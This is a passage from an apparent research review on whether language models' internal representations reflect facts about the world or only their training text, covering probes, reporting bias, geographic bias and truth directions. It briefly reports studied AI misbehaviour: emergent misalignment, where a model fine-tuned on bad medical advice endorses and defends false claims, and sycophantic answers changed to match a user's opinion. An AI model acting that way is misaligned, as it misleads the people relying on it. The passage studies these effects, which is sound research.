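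### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested language models on findings from 2023. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote an altered version of each, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases" throughout the results. The model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity,

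perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where t is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers counted only the answers from the fifth of experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item, human accuracy rose only to 66.2%.

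The researchers checked for leakage in several ways. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared as preprints before training ended. They also compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because a model may have memorised text that it predicts easily but that is hard to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not.

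But that second check is weak, because in models with known training data, the scores of articles in the data overlapped heavily with the scores of articles outside it. A much stronger control was a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items. It also beat the experts.

The models did much worse when they had only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were not simply recognising odd sentences. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models combine information from the whole abstract.

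But scientists usually write an abstract after they know the result, and their description of the background may hint at it. An edit could also clash subtly with the rest of the abstract, despite the researchers' quality control. Either would help a model that has the full text, even if it knew nothing about how brains work. A cleaner test would use a plan that scientists wrote before running the experiment.

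*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at this test. High accuracy therefore doesn't require anything like human reading. Since perplexity comes from the model's output probabilities, neither experiment shows how the model represents the findings internally.

### Models with an early cutoff

Another way to control leakage is to train a model only on old documents. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913.

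Keeping later facts out was difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes, which the team tried to remove. Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce later facts, because the example answers usually come from modern people or models. The team built its example answers from the wording of pre-1913 documents instead.

Other models show how easily such precautions fail. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified who was the American president in 1936.

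To check whether text from after the cutoffs had leaked into the training data, researchers measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025 were to each model. For models trained on historical text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while for a modern Llama model it changed little over time. The cutoffs clearly had an effect, but small leaks are still possible, because later events often involve unfamiliar words that would raise surprise even if a few modern facts had slipped in.

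*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish from before 1918, lists other models of this kind. One is ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could fit a probe to each version's activations for city names and try to predict later population growth. Checking the predictions against actual growth would test the representation against independent evidence, and a projection of past growth would serve as a simple baseline.

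### Household surveys

In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models to estimate figures such as household wealth and home values. Each prompt gave a place's coordinates, its address and up to ten nearby places from an online map. The correct answers came from surveys and official statistics.

The table gives r², the squared correlation between estimates and published values, after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled places. The simple baseline is the best of three methods that used the same prompt information without a pretrained language model. One of them averages the values of the five nearest labelled places.

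| Quantity | Source | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Simple baseline | Satellite images of night lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | WorldPop, worldwide | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth | Surveys in 48 countries | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Women's education | Surveys in 48 countries | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Women's body mass index | Surveys in 48 countries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
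| Mean income | US Census Bureau | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Home value | Zillow | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The language models clearly contributed something, mainly through place names. With only the coordinates, GPT-3.5's r² for population density fell from 0.73 to 0.22, and Llama 2's fell to 0.

By Garg's formula, GPT-3.5 closes 68% of the gap between the simple baseline's r² and a perfect r² of 1 for home values, but only 16% for body mass index. These shares are minimums, because the highest achievable r² is below 1 in both cases. Part of the difference may come from the surveys, whose organisers shift each location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 10 kilometres in the countryside to protect privacy.

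Leakage could also contribute. Zillow, an American property company, publishes home values by ZIP code, while averages for individual villages are less likely to appear on ordinary web pages. Manvi and colleagues kept the test places out of the fine-tuning data, but the values for those places could still have been in the models' original training text.

The advantage on the surveys also shrank with more labelled examples. With 10,000, GPT-3.5's r² was only 0.04 to 0.11 higher than the simple baseline's, depending on the question. An average over many countries can also hide regional slants. For this reason, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) compares models' errors about neighbourhoods with census figures.

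These scores all measure what the models output after fine-tuning, so *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists GeoLLM as a test of knowledge rather than of internal representations.

Satellite images can help check text because they don't come from anyone's writing. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (2025) compares household wealth measured by surveys in Africa with three sources: satellite images, text a language model writes when given only a location and year, and text an AI agent finds online. A neighbourhood's wealth affects both how it looks from above and what people write about it. If images and text agree for that reason, their agreement is evidence about the neighbourhood, unlike agreement between two pages that copied the same figure.

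### Official statistics in the activations

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested the activations of Llama 3 models directly. They had the models complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the answers with the predictions of a linear probe on the same prompt's activations. They always tested the probe on states or regions they had not used to fit it, which is stricter than holding out random counties.

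These are the rank correlations with official figures for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Statistic | Area | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people | German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |

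The model often wrote the exact official population, especially for large counties, which looks like recall. For less common statistics, its written answers clustered on a few values, while the probe gave a smooth spread of estimates that were rarely exact. We would expect this if the probe's estimates were based on general information about a county, such as how rural or wealthy it is.

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the models "know more than they say". However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on correct figures for other counties. The probe could have learned from those figures that poorer counties have more overdue mortgages, even if the model had not learned that link.

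They partly addressed this by training a small neural network without official figures for the target statistic. It learned from the model's written answers for that statistic and from official figures for the others. Its correlations were on average 7.2 percentage points higher than those of the written answers, so at least some of the information doesn't depend on official figures for the target statistic.

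In another experiment, the researchers fitted the probe to whole states or regions and used it to estimate figures for the smaller areas inside them. They compared it with a simple baseline that gave every county its state's figure. The probe generally did better in the United States, but the baseline performed well on many of the German statistics.

They also tested whether activations help fill gaps in a table of statistics. Standard methods can estimate a missing unemployment rate from a county's population, income and other figures. Adding the activations for the county's name reduced the average error by 14% for US counties, so the activations contained information that the other columns did not.

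But all the statistics were public, and most dated from 2019, several years before the models were released. Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may therefore have been in the training text, and suggest repeating the work with proprietary data. If tests on a company's unpublished records gave similar results for an open model, and the probe also beat estimates from public statistics, copying would be a much less likely explanation for what the activations contain.

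## Do representations follow the text or the world when the two disagree?

A model that copies its training text and a model that uses the text to infer facts about the world will give the same answer when the text is accurate, as it is on the latitude of Lagos. When the text is misleading, the first model will make a predictable mistake that the second may avoid.

To run such a test, a researcher needs to know what the text contains and have an independent check on it. Both are available for the colours of ordinary objects.

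### Green bananas

People seldom write that a banana is yellow, because readers already assume it, but they do mention when one is green. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Someone who estimated banana colours from these two counts alone would conclude that 81% of bananas are green.

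To measure this reporting bias across many objects, they paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They rejected any submission that did not make spinach mostly green. The ratings are a good independent check, since people learn the colour of bananas mainly by looking at them. For the text's version, the researchers counted how often each colour word comes before the object's name:

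P(colour | object) = count(colour, object) / Σ count(each of the 11 colours, object).

They sorted the objects into three groups: 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that could be any colour, such as cars. If writers leave out the obvious, they should mention colour least often for the first group. In the digitised books, a colour word came before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for the first group, 9.7% for the second and 20.3% for the third.

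The language models of the time did no better than the counts. On single-colour objects, the counts gave the right colour 43.9% of the time. The best versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT were right 42.9%, 40.4% and 34.3% of the time when completing sentences such as "Most bananas are", even though Paik and colleagues tried several sentences and kept the best result for each object.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. The table shows their results with five solved examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 sizes are third-party estimates.

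| Source of the answer | Right colour, all objects | Right colour, single-colour objects | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
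| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The smaller models match the book counts better than they match people, while the largest ones match people better. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. Liu and colleagues discuss ten mistakes by the largest PaLM model and consider only one of them, a red picnic basket, clear-cut.

Without the five examples, the largest PaLM model gave the right colour for only 42.6% of all objects. Examples about five other objects don't give the colour of a carrot, so most of the information must have been in the model already, and the examples probably helped by showing what kind of answer was wanted. A model can therefore give a biased answer even when it has the correct information.

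The comparison doesn't quite show that the largest models corrected their text, because the counts cover only colour words placed just before the object's name. A sentence such as "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" adds nothing to the count for yellow, although a model can learn from it. Liu and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that words like "most" may tend to accompany typical colours. If so, the large models have overcome the limits of these counts by using text that the counts leave out. The researchers could not settle this because they counted words in Google Books and not in the models' own training data.

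Repeating the test on a newer model wouldn't necessarily help, since many current models have also trained on pictures.

### Places that few people write about

More parameters don't seem to fix geographic bias in the same way. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended Gurnee and Tegmark's place probes to smaller models. In every model, the representations were more accurate for countries of the Global North (roughly, the richer ones), and the larger models were more biased. Larger models could improve everywhere and still be more biased if they improve most for the places people write about most.

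One plausible reason for the contrast with colour is that the two biases leave different amounts of information in the text. Books probably contain enough scattered sentences about bananas for a large model to work out that they are yellow, but there may be too little text about a rarely mentioned village for a model of any size to learn from.

A slant can also affect how models describe the people who live in a place. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) reused the map prompts from their work on household surveys, but without fine-tuning, because it could have introduced slants of its own. They asked chat models to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. On measurable topics, the ratings followed the facts closely, with best rank correlations of 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density.

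They then asked the models to rate the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of each place's residents. A fair model should give every place the same rating, rate at random or refuse. Instead, the ratings rose with infant survival, a stand-in for living conditions, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70. The models consistently rated people in Africa less attractive than people in Europe.

To compare models, Manvi and colleagues defined a bias score,

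B = ρ × MAD × a²,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and a measure such as infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts that the model answers. Suppose a model rates three places 5.3, 5.9 and 6.7, in order of infant survival. Then ρ is 1, MAD is about 0.49, and B is 0.49 if it always answers. Ratings of 3.3, 6.7 and 9.5 in the same order would give 2.13. Refusing half the prompts would bring that down to 0.53.

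GPT-4 Turbo was significantly less biased than Gemini Pro, but a model's most likely rating can hide bias. Where the researchers had access to the probabilities behind each rating, they could also compute the average rating the model would give. This average can vary with wealth even when the most likely rating is the same everywhere, and the researchers conclude that all the models are probably biased to some degree. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 otherwise neutral prompts that force a choice between regions. Because the model has to favour a region each time, only a consistent pattern of choices counts as evidence of bias.

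### When the text is part of the fact

A thermometer can show that a temperature rating is wrong, but no instrument can do this for a rating of how attractive a country's residents are. If writers describe people in poor places less favourably, the ratings could accurately summarise writers' attitudes and still be worthless as information about the residents. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on which of the two the rating is supposed to measure.

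Some facts consist partly of what people have written and agreed. A satellite can locate a fence between two countries, but whether that fence is the border depends on treaties, laws and recognition by other governments, much of which exists only as text. Suppose the maps in each country's language show the same valley as part of that country. A model that gives a different answer in each language has correctly learned what each country claims, but it would be wrong to present either claim as undisputed.

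A tester can ask separately who administers the valley, who claims it and which governments accept each claim. Documents are direct evidence for the second and third questions, so checking a model against them isn't circular in the way it was for Lagos. Even the colour test is partly a matter of convention, because English speakers collectively decide where orange stops and red begins. That is partly why people's ratings are the right answer key for it.

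The problem is harder when nearly everyone agrees on a claim whose truth doesn't depend on agreement. A model could represent such a claim as true, or only as something people say.

### A direction for truth

Researchers have looked for truth inside models in the same way as they looked for latitude. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote lists of simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They ran them through Llama-2 and took the difference between the average activations,

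θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

A statement's score is how far its activation lies along the direction θ. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each includes both true and false ones.

θ could instead mark probable text, since true sentences are usually more probable. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and text probability correlated at −0.63 for negated statements about cities and at −0.89 for negated translations. They also fitted a probe to text with no factual content that ended in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. This probe did well where truth and probability go together but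 worse than chance on some lists where they conflict, so the truth probes had found something besides probability.

To test whether the model uses the direction θ, they added it to the activations of false statements while the model labelled the statements true or false. They measured the effect as the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that the edit closes. Suppose the model gives "TRUE" 80 percentage points more probability than "FALSE" for true statements, and 60 points less for false ones. An edit that moves the difference for false statements from −60 to +59 closes 119 of the 140 points, an effect of 0.85. One of the directions in the 13-billion-parameter model had this effect, and the reverse edit scored 0.97.

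The direction found from merely likely text also worked, though less well, at 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because they measured the effect on unnegated translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. So the interventions are weaker evidence than the negation results that θ represents truth rather than probability.

They also concede that they can't separate truth from common belief. For uncontroversial statements such as "Paris is in France", the labels "true" and "commonly believed" are identical.

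### Whose judgment does the probe find?

The difficulty is worse for methods that use no labels. Burns and colleagues proposed one that takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a direction that minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

averaged over the pairs, where p is the probe's output between 0 and 1. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

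Many properties other than truth satisfy this. If Alice believes x⁺ and rejects x⁻, then "Alice would agree" takes the values 1 and 0, and the whole expression is zero whether or not Alice is right. "Most people would agree" does almost as well. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that this kind of coherence can't isolate truth, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Farquhar and co-authors proved that for any probe found this way, there is an arbitrary one that scores equally well. In their experiments, such methods also failed when truth was not the most prominent difference between the statements.

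Labels remove the arbitrariness, because the tester specifies which statements are true. But a probe trained on those labels can still track common belief rather than truth if common belief fits the labels equally well.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a truth probe's score for a statement changes with the text that comes before it. It often should, because whether "the children are wet" is true of a picture depends on what else is known about the picture. On science questions with Llama-2-7B, one probe gave answers an average score of 0.50 with no supporting text, 0.92 after premises that supported them and 0.10 after premises that contradicted them. In a larger model, they also moved the activation of a premise toward "false", and the score of the conclusion that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the probe's direction when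 it draws inferences.

But the same probe also responded to irrelevant text. An unrelated premise, or one replaced by random characters, moved its score a little over half as far as the relevant premise did. For probes fitted to statements without premises, irrelevant text often had about as much effect as relevant text. Training a model to follow instructions made matters worse in one respect, because its later layers became more likely to represent whatever the text asserted as true, even when that contradicted the model's earlier assessment.

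Fiction gives another reason for caution. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used lists for five kinds of truth, including facts about the world and facts about invented worlds, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novels. Probes fitted to one kind transferred well to the others. The statement about the ring is correct only because of a book, so a direction that tracked agreement with the relevant text would transfer in the same way. But people call both kinds of fact "true", so the transfer doesn't prove that the direction concerns text.

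The same probes failed almost completely, with an AUC of about 0.55, on answers that a chat model had changed to agree with a user's stated opinion. A probe fitted to all the lists together did well on everything, so a general direction exists even though probes fitted to one list don't find it. But pushing the activations along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The model may therefore not rely on the most general truth direction that a tester can extract.

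### What people used to believe

Researchers can use old scientific errors to separate truth from at least some beliefs. Physicists in Darwin's time thought that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and many books of the period state this as fact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected false statements that 15 characters would have believed, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a typical Victorian spiritualist, and matched them by topic with false statements that the same character would have rejected.

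They fitted a truth probe to Llama 3.3, a text model with 70 billion parameters, using Marks and Tegmark's lists, and then applied the probe to the new statements.

| Kind of statement | True today? | Believed at the time? | Average truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted then and now | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Believed then, since refuted | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected at the time | No | No | −0.97 |

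The refuted beliefs scored slightly lower on the probe than the statements nobody accepted. They should have scored higher if the probe had detected whether people in some large body of writing assert a statement. Modern truths that the character's era rejected did not score significantly lower than truths it accepted, although Sturgeon and colleagues could not match those two lists by topic.

A second probe could tell beliefs that were later refuted from statements rejected at the time with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). So the activations contain information about what people of an era believed, and the truth probe hardly responds to it.

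The cosine is less impressive than it looks, for a reason that Ying and colleagues give. Activations have thousands of dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than a hundred, and meaningless differences in the rest can hide real similarity between two probes. In their experiments, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version weighted by how much the activations actually vary,

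(uᵀΣv) / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

where u and v are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations, accounted for 98%. The average scores in the table don't have this problem, and they are the better evidence.

A more basic limit is that the labels follow today's scientific consensus. Modern writers often say that there is no aether, so a probe for current common belief would produce the same table. The experiment separates truth from past belief but not from current belief. The statements also came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and old-fashioned terms such as "aether" may have helped the second probe. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

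The model trained only on text from before 1913 would allow a stricter test, since its corpus contains the old beliefs without most of the later corrections. But if a truth probe on that model scored the aether as real, that wouldn't show that the model represents only opinion, because a careful physicist who had read the same texts might have reached the same conclusion. No learner can mark a claim as false when all its evidence supports it, so the informative cases are popular errors that a minority of writers in the corpus refuted.

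Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model play the characters. With a suitable instruction, it claimed the character's identity every time. Truth scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for the character's false beliefs (by 0.91) than for matched falsehoods (by 1.88), so the role did affect the activations. Training the model on 300 of each character's answers raised the scores of those false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the trained model defended the false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both in the character's time and now.

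Other training had a much larger effect. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly across many subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In a model trained this way on bad medical advice, false claims such as Holocaust denial rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. Medical advice provides no evidence about the Holocaust, so new text can shift the truth direction, whatever it measures, for reasons unrelated to the facts in question.

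### When answers and probes disagree

A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model writes the wrong one, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the truth and repeats its sources' mistakes. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such cases in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On a set of claims written by online workers, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On two other sets, the gap was less than five percentage points.

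Most disagreements arose where the model's answer or the probe was uncertain. The probe's confidence also matched its accuracy better, which explains much of its lead. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were rare, except on the workers' claims, where the probe also made many errors. The probe had also been trained on correct answers, unlike the model. After similar training, GPT-2 XL's own answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the three sets. So a probe's advantage usually isn't a sign of hidden knowledge that contradicts the text.

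### How a model could be more accurate than its sources

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for correcting a mistake. Suppose 70% of the pages that give Eskby's latitude repeat the misprinted 19° and 30% have the correct 9°. If the model gives the two figures probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average loss on that token is 0.61. If it gives the correct figure 0.99 and the misprint 0.01, the loss is 3.23. The model minimizes its loss by reproducing the proportions in the text. It could still come to represent the correct value if that improves its predictions elsewhere, which could happen in at least three ways.

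The simplest way for a model to be more accurate than a typical writer is to combine conflicting reports. If writers are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of 5 writers is right 84% of the time and the majority of 11 is right 92%. A model would match this accuracy if its most probable answer followed the majority. If all 11 writers copied from one source, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

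Facts constrain one another regardless of how often each is stated. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres. If travel writers describe Eskby as a two-hour drive north of a town at 8°, then 9° is plausible, but 19° would make the drive more than 1,200 kilometres. The correct position helps predict many sentences about distances, climate and neighbouring towns, so it is useful for a model to represent even when most pages that state the latitude are wrong.

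Writers also differ in reliability. For a choice between two answers that are equally likely at the outset, the best weight for an independent writer who is right with probability r is

log(r / (1 − r)).

If two surveyors who are each right 95% of the time say 9°, and five careless bloggers who are each right 60% of the time say 19°, the surveyors' combined weight in log-odds is 5.9 and the bloggers' is 2.0. The odds are therefore about 48 to 1 in favour of 9°, even though more people say 19°. Predicting text trains a model, to some extent, to tell such writers apart, because survey reports and careless blogs continue differently.

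Experiments support the idea that models use constraints, since models inferred the locations of the hidden and invented cities from separate distances and bearings. The distances to the hidden Paris were noisy, so that result is also modest evidence that models combine conflicting reports. But the noise was not systematically biased, and nothing in the training data contradicted the right answer as firmly as a widely copied misprint would.

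For colour, the largest models were more accurate than the most common word pairs, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate than the text as a whole. For reliability, the evidence so far covers only a precondition for discounting unreliable writers. Llama 3.3 represents what a Victorian would have believed separately from what its truth probe detects, and a model would need some such separation to discount an unreliable writer. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether Llama 3.3 discounts unreliable writers when learning a new fact. A direct test could train a model on descriptions of an invented country by a few accurate writers and many inaccurate ones, then check whether its activations match the accurate or the inaccurate descriptions.

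## Do concepts learned from text match human perception?

People's ratings can show whether a model has learned individual facts, such as that bananas are yellow, but people also perceive how similar things are to each other. Sighted people find orange closer to red than to blue, and they largely agree on how much closer. If a model has learned from text what colour words mean to the people who use them, the similarities it assigns to those words should follow the same pattern.

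### Comparing two tables

To test this, a researcher asks people to rate how similar the items in each pair are, computes the model's similarity for the same pairs, and correlates the two sets of numbers. This method is called representational similarity analysis. The invented example below uses four colour words, which make six pairs.

| Pair | People's rating | Model's similarity |
|---|---|---|
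| Red, orange | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Blue, green | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Orange, green | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Red, blue | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Red, green | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Orange, blue | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of rows, people and the model put 13 in the same order and 2 in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73. Both disagreements involve red and green, whose similarity the model overrates, perhaps because texts about traffic lights and Christmas mention them together. For the same table, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.83 and Pearson's correlation is 0.81, so scores from studies that use different measures aren't directly comparable.

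This comparison has no fitted weights, so the tester can't accidentally supply the structure, as can happen with a probe. But it doesn't show which colour each word refers to, just as the map drawn from newspaper text didn't show which way was north. If every word moved one place around an evenly spaced colour wheel, all the similarities would stay the same.

### Colour words and colour space

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models of the time. For the human side, they used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 coloured chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The researchers kept the 18 most common colour words, placed each at the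 average position of the chips it named, and defined the similarity of two words as

exp(−0.001 × distance²).

Words 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and words 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08. Beyond 50 units, similarity stays close to zero, on the assumption that very different colours don't look any more different as the distance grows.

With example sentences from the web, BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.26 and ELECTRA's reached 0.25. A τ of 0.26 means about 63% of the comparisons were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. RoBERTa reached 0.33 on colour words without a sentence, but scores in that setting varied widely between layers.

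Static word vectors reached 0.23 on the same test. The language models' lead here is small and depends on choosing the best layer. BERT's average across layers was 0.20. Abdou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the language models capture colour space markedly better than simple word statistics do.

They also fitted a linear map from word representations to CIELAB coordinates. Its selectivity, the gap between its score on the real colours and its score on shuffled ones, was 0.74 to 0.78 for the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA and 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler word statistics. This apparently much stronger result may have the same weakness as the invented model with one switch per country. The map's input for each chip was a weighted average of the representations of the words people had used for it, and the same 18 words covered all the chips. Even if each word had an arbitrary representation,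 the map could learn roughly where "blue" and "green" belong from some chips, then place a held-out chip that people called both somewhere between them. It couldn't do this with shuffled colours, so selectivity would be high even if the representations had no colour structure. Holding out whole words would be a better test.

The similarity scores also varied with how people use each word. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched colour space less well, and words that more often directly modify a noun matched it better. The study detected no effect from how often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow", but with only 18 words it could have missed a small one.

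### Rotating the world

A few labelled examples can teach a model which colour each word refers to. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a text-only model some words from a family, such as colours or directions, and tested whether it could connect the whole family to a simple description of a world. They report that a model could learn the words it was shown and also appeared to generalise to several others. They suggest that text may teach a model a conceptual structure rich enough that only a little extra data is needed to connect it to the world.

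Testing whether concepts match perception is hard because ordinary text already contains the answers. Web pages list colour codes beside colour names, and many sentences say that north is at the top of a map. A rotated-world control turns everything by the same amount, which makes the usual pairings wrong but preserves the relations between the words. A scrambled world, which breaks those relations too, is a useful comparison.

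| Word | Ordinary world | Rotated world | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Up | Right | Right |
| East | Right | Down | Up |
| South | Down | Left | Down |
| West | Left | Up | Left |

Suppose the examples cover only north and east. In the ordinary world, a model can get south right by recalling how maps look. In the rotated world, recall gives the wrong answer, but a model that represents south as the opposite of north can infer that south is left. The same reasoning fails in the scrambled world, where south is down.

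If a model could learn any relabelling equally well, including the scrambled one, its success would show little about the structure it had learned from text, because it might just be copying pairings from the prompt. If it did well in ordinary and rotated worlds but poorly in scrambled ones, that would be evidence that it had the structure before it saw the prompt. For directions, this is still a modest achievement, because many writers state outright that south is the opposite of north. Colour is a harder case, since few writers explain how different turquoise is from olive.

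### Six kinds of sensation

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli would seem to people. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The table gives the highest Pearson correlation any model achieved.

| Sensation | How the prompt described it | Correlation with people | Best model |
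|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hexadecimal colour code | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Name of the flavour | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Name of the instrument | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three highest scores are for the sensations that the prompt described with numbers. The loudness test used tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a program could probably do well by rating tones as less similar the further apart their decibel values were. A model could compare colour codes in the same way, since they give the amounts of red, green and blue. Instrument names such as "cello" and "flute" contain no numbers to compare, and the correlation for timbre is less than half as high. These differences therefore don't show that text describes pitch better than timbre. Testing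 that would require comparing each score with what simple arithmetic on the prompt achieves.

Noise in the human ratings also limits how closely a model can match them. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. The score of 0.57 for consonants is therefore less disappointing than it looks.

People hear two notes an octave apart, where one frequency is twice the other, as more alike than two notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings also had a peak at the octave. But musicians have written a great deal about octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned them when asked to explain its ratings, so it may have learned this from descriptions of how notes sound.

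GPT-4 also trained on images, but this didn't seem to help it with colour in particular. Its correlation was higher than the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer text. The test may have been unlikely to reveal a benefit from images, though, because photographs don't normally come with a colour code for each object.

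### Strong on emotion, weak on the body

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) makes the widest comparison, covering 4,442 English words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the words on 18 dimensions, following almost the same instructions as the people in two large published surveys. Seven dimensions concern qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. The other 11 measure how much people experience it through each of six senses, including touch and sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

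| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Exciting or calm | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 non-sensory dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

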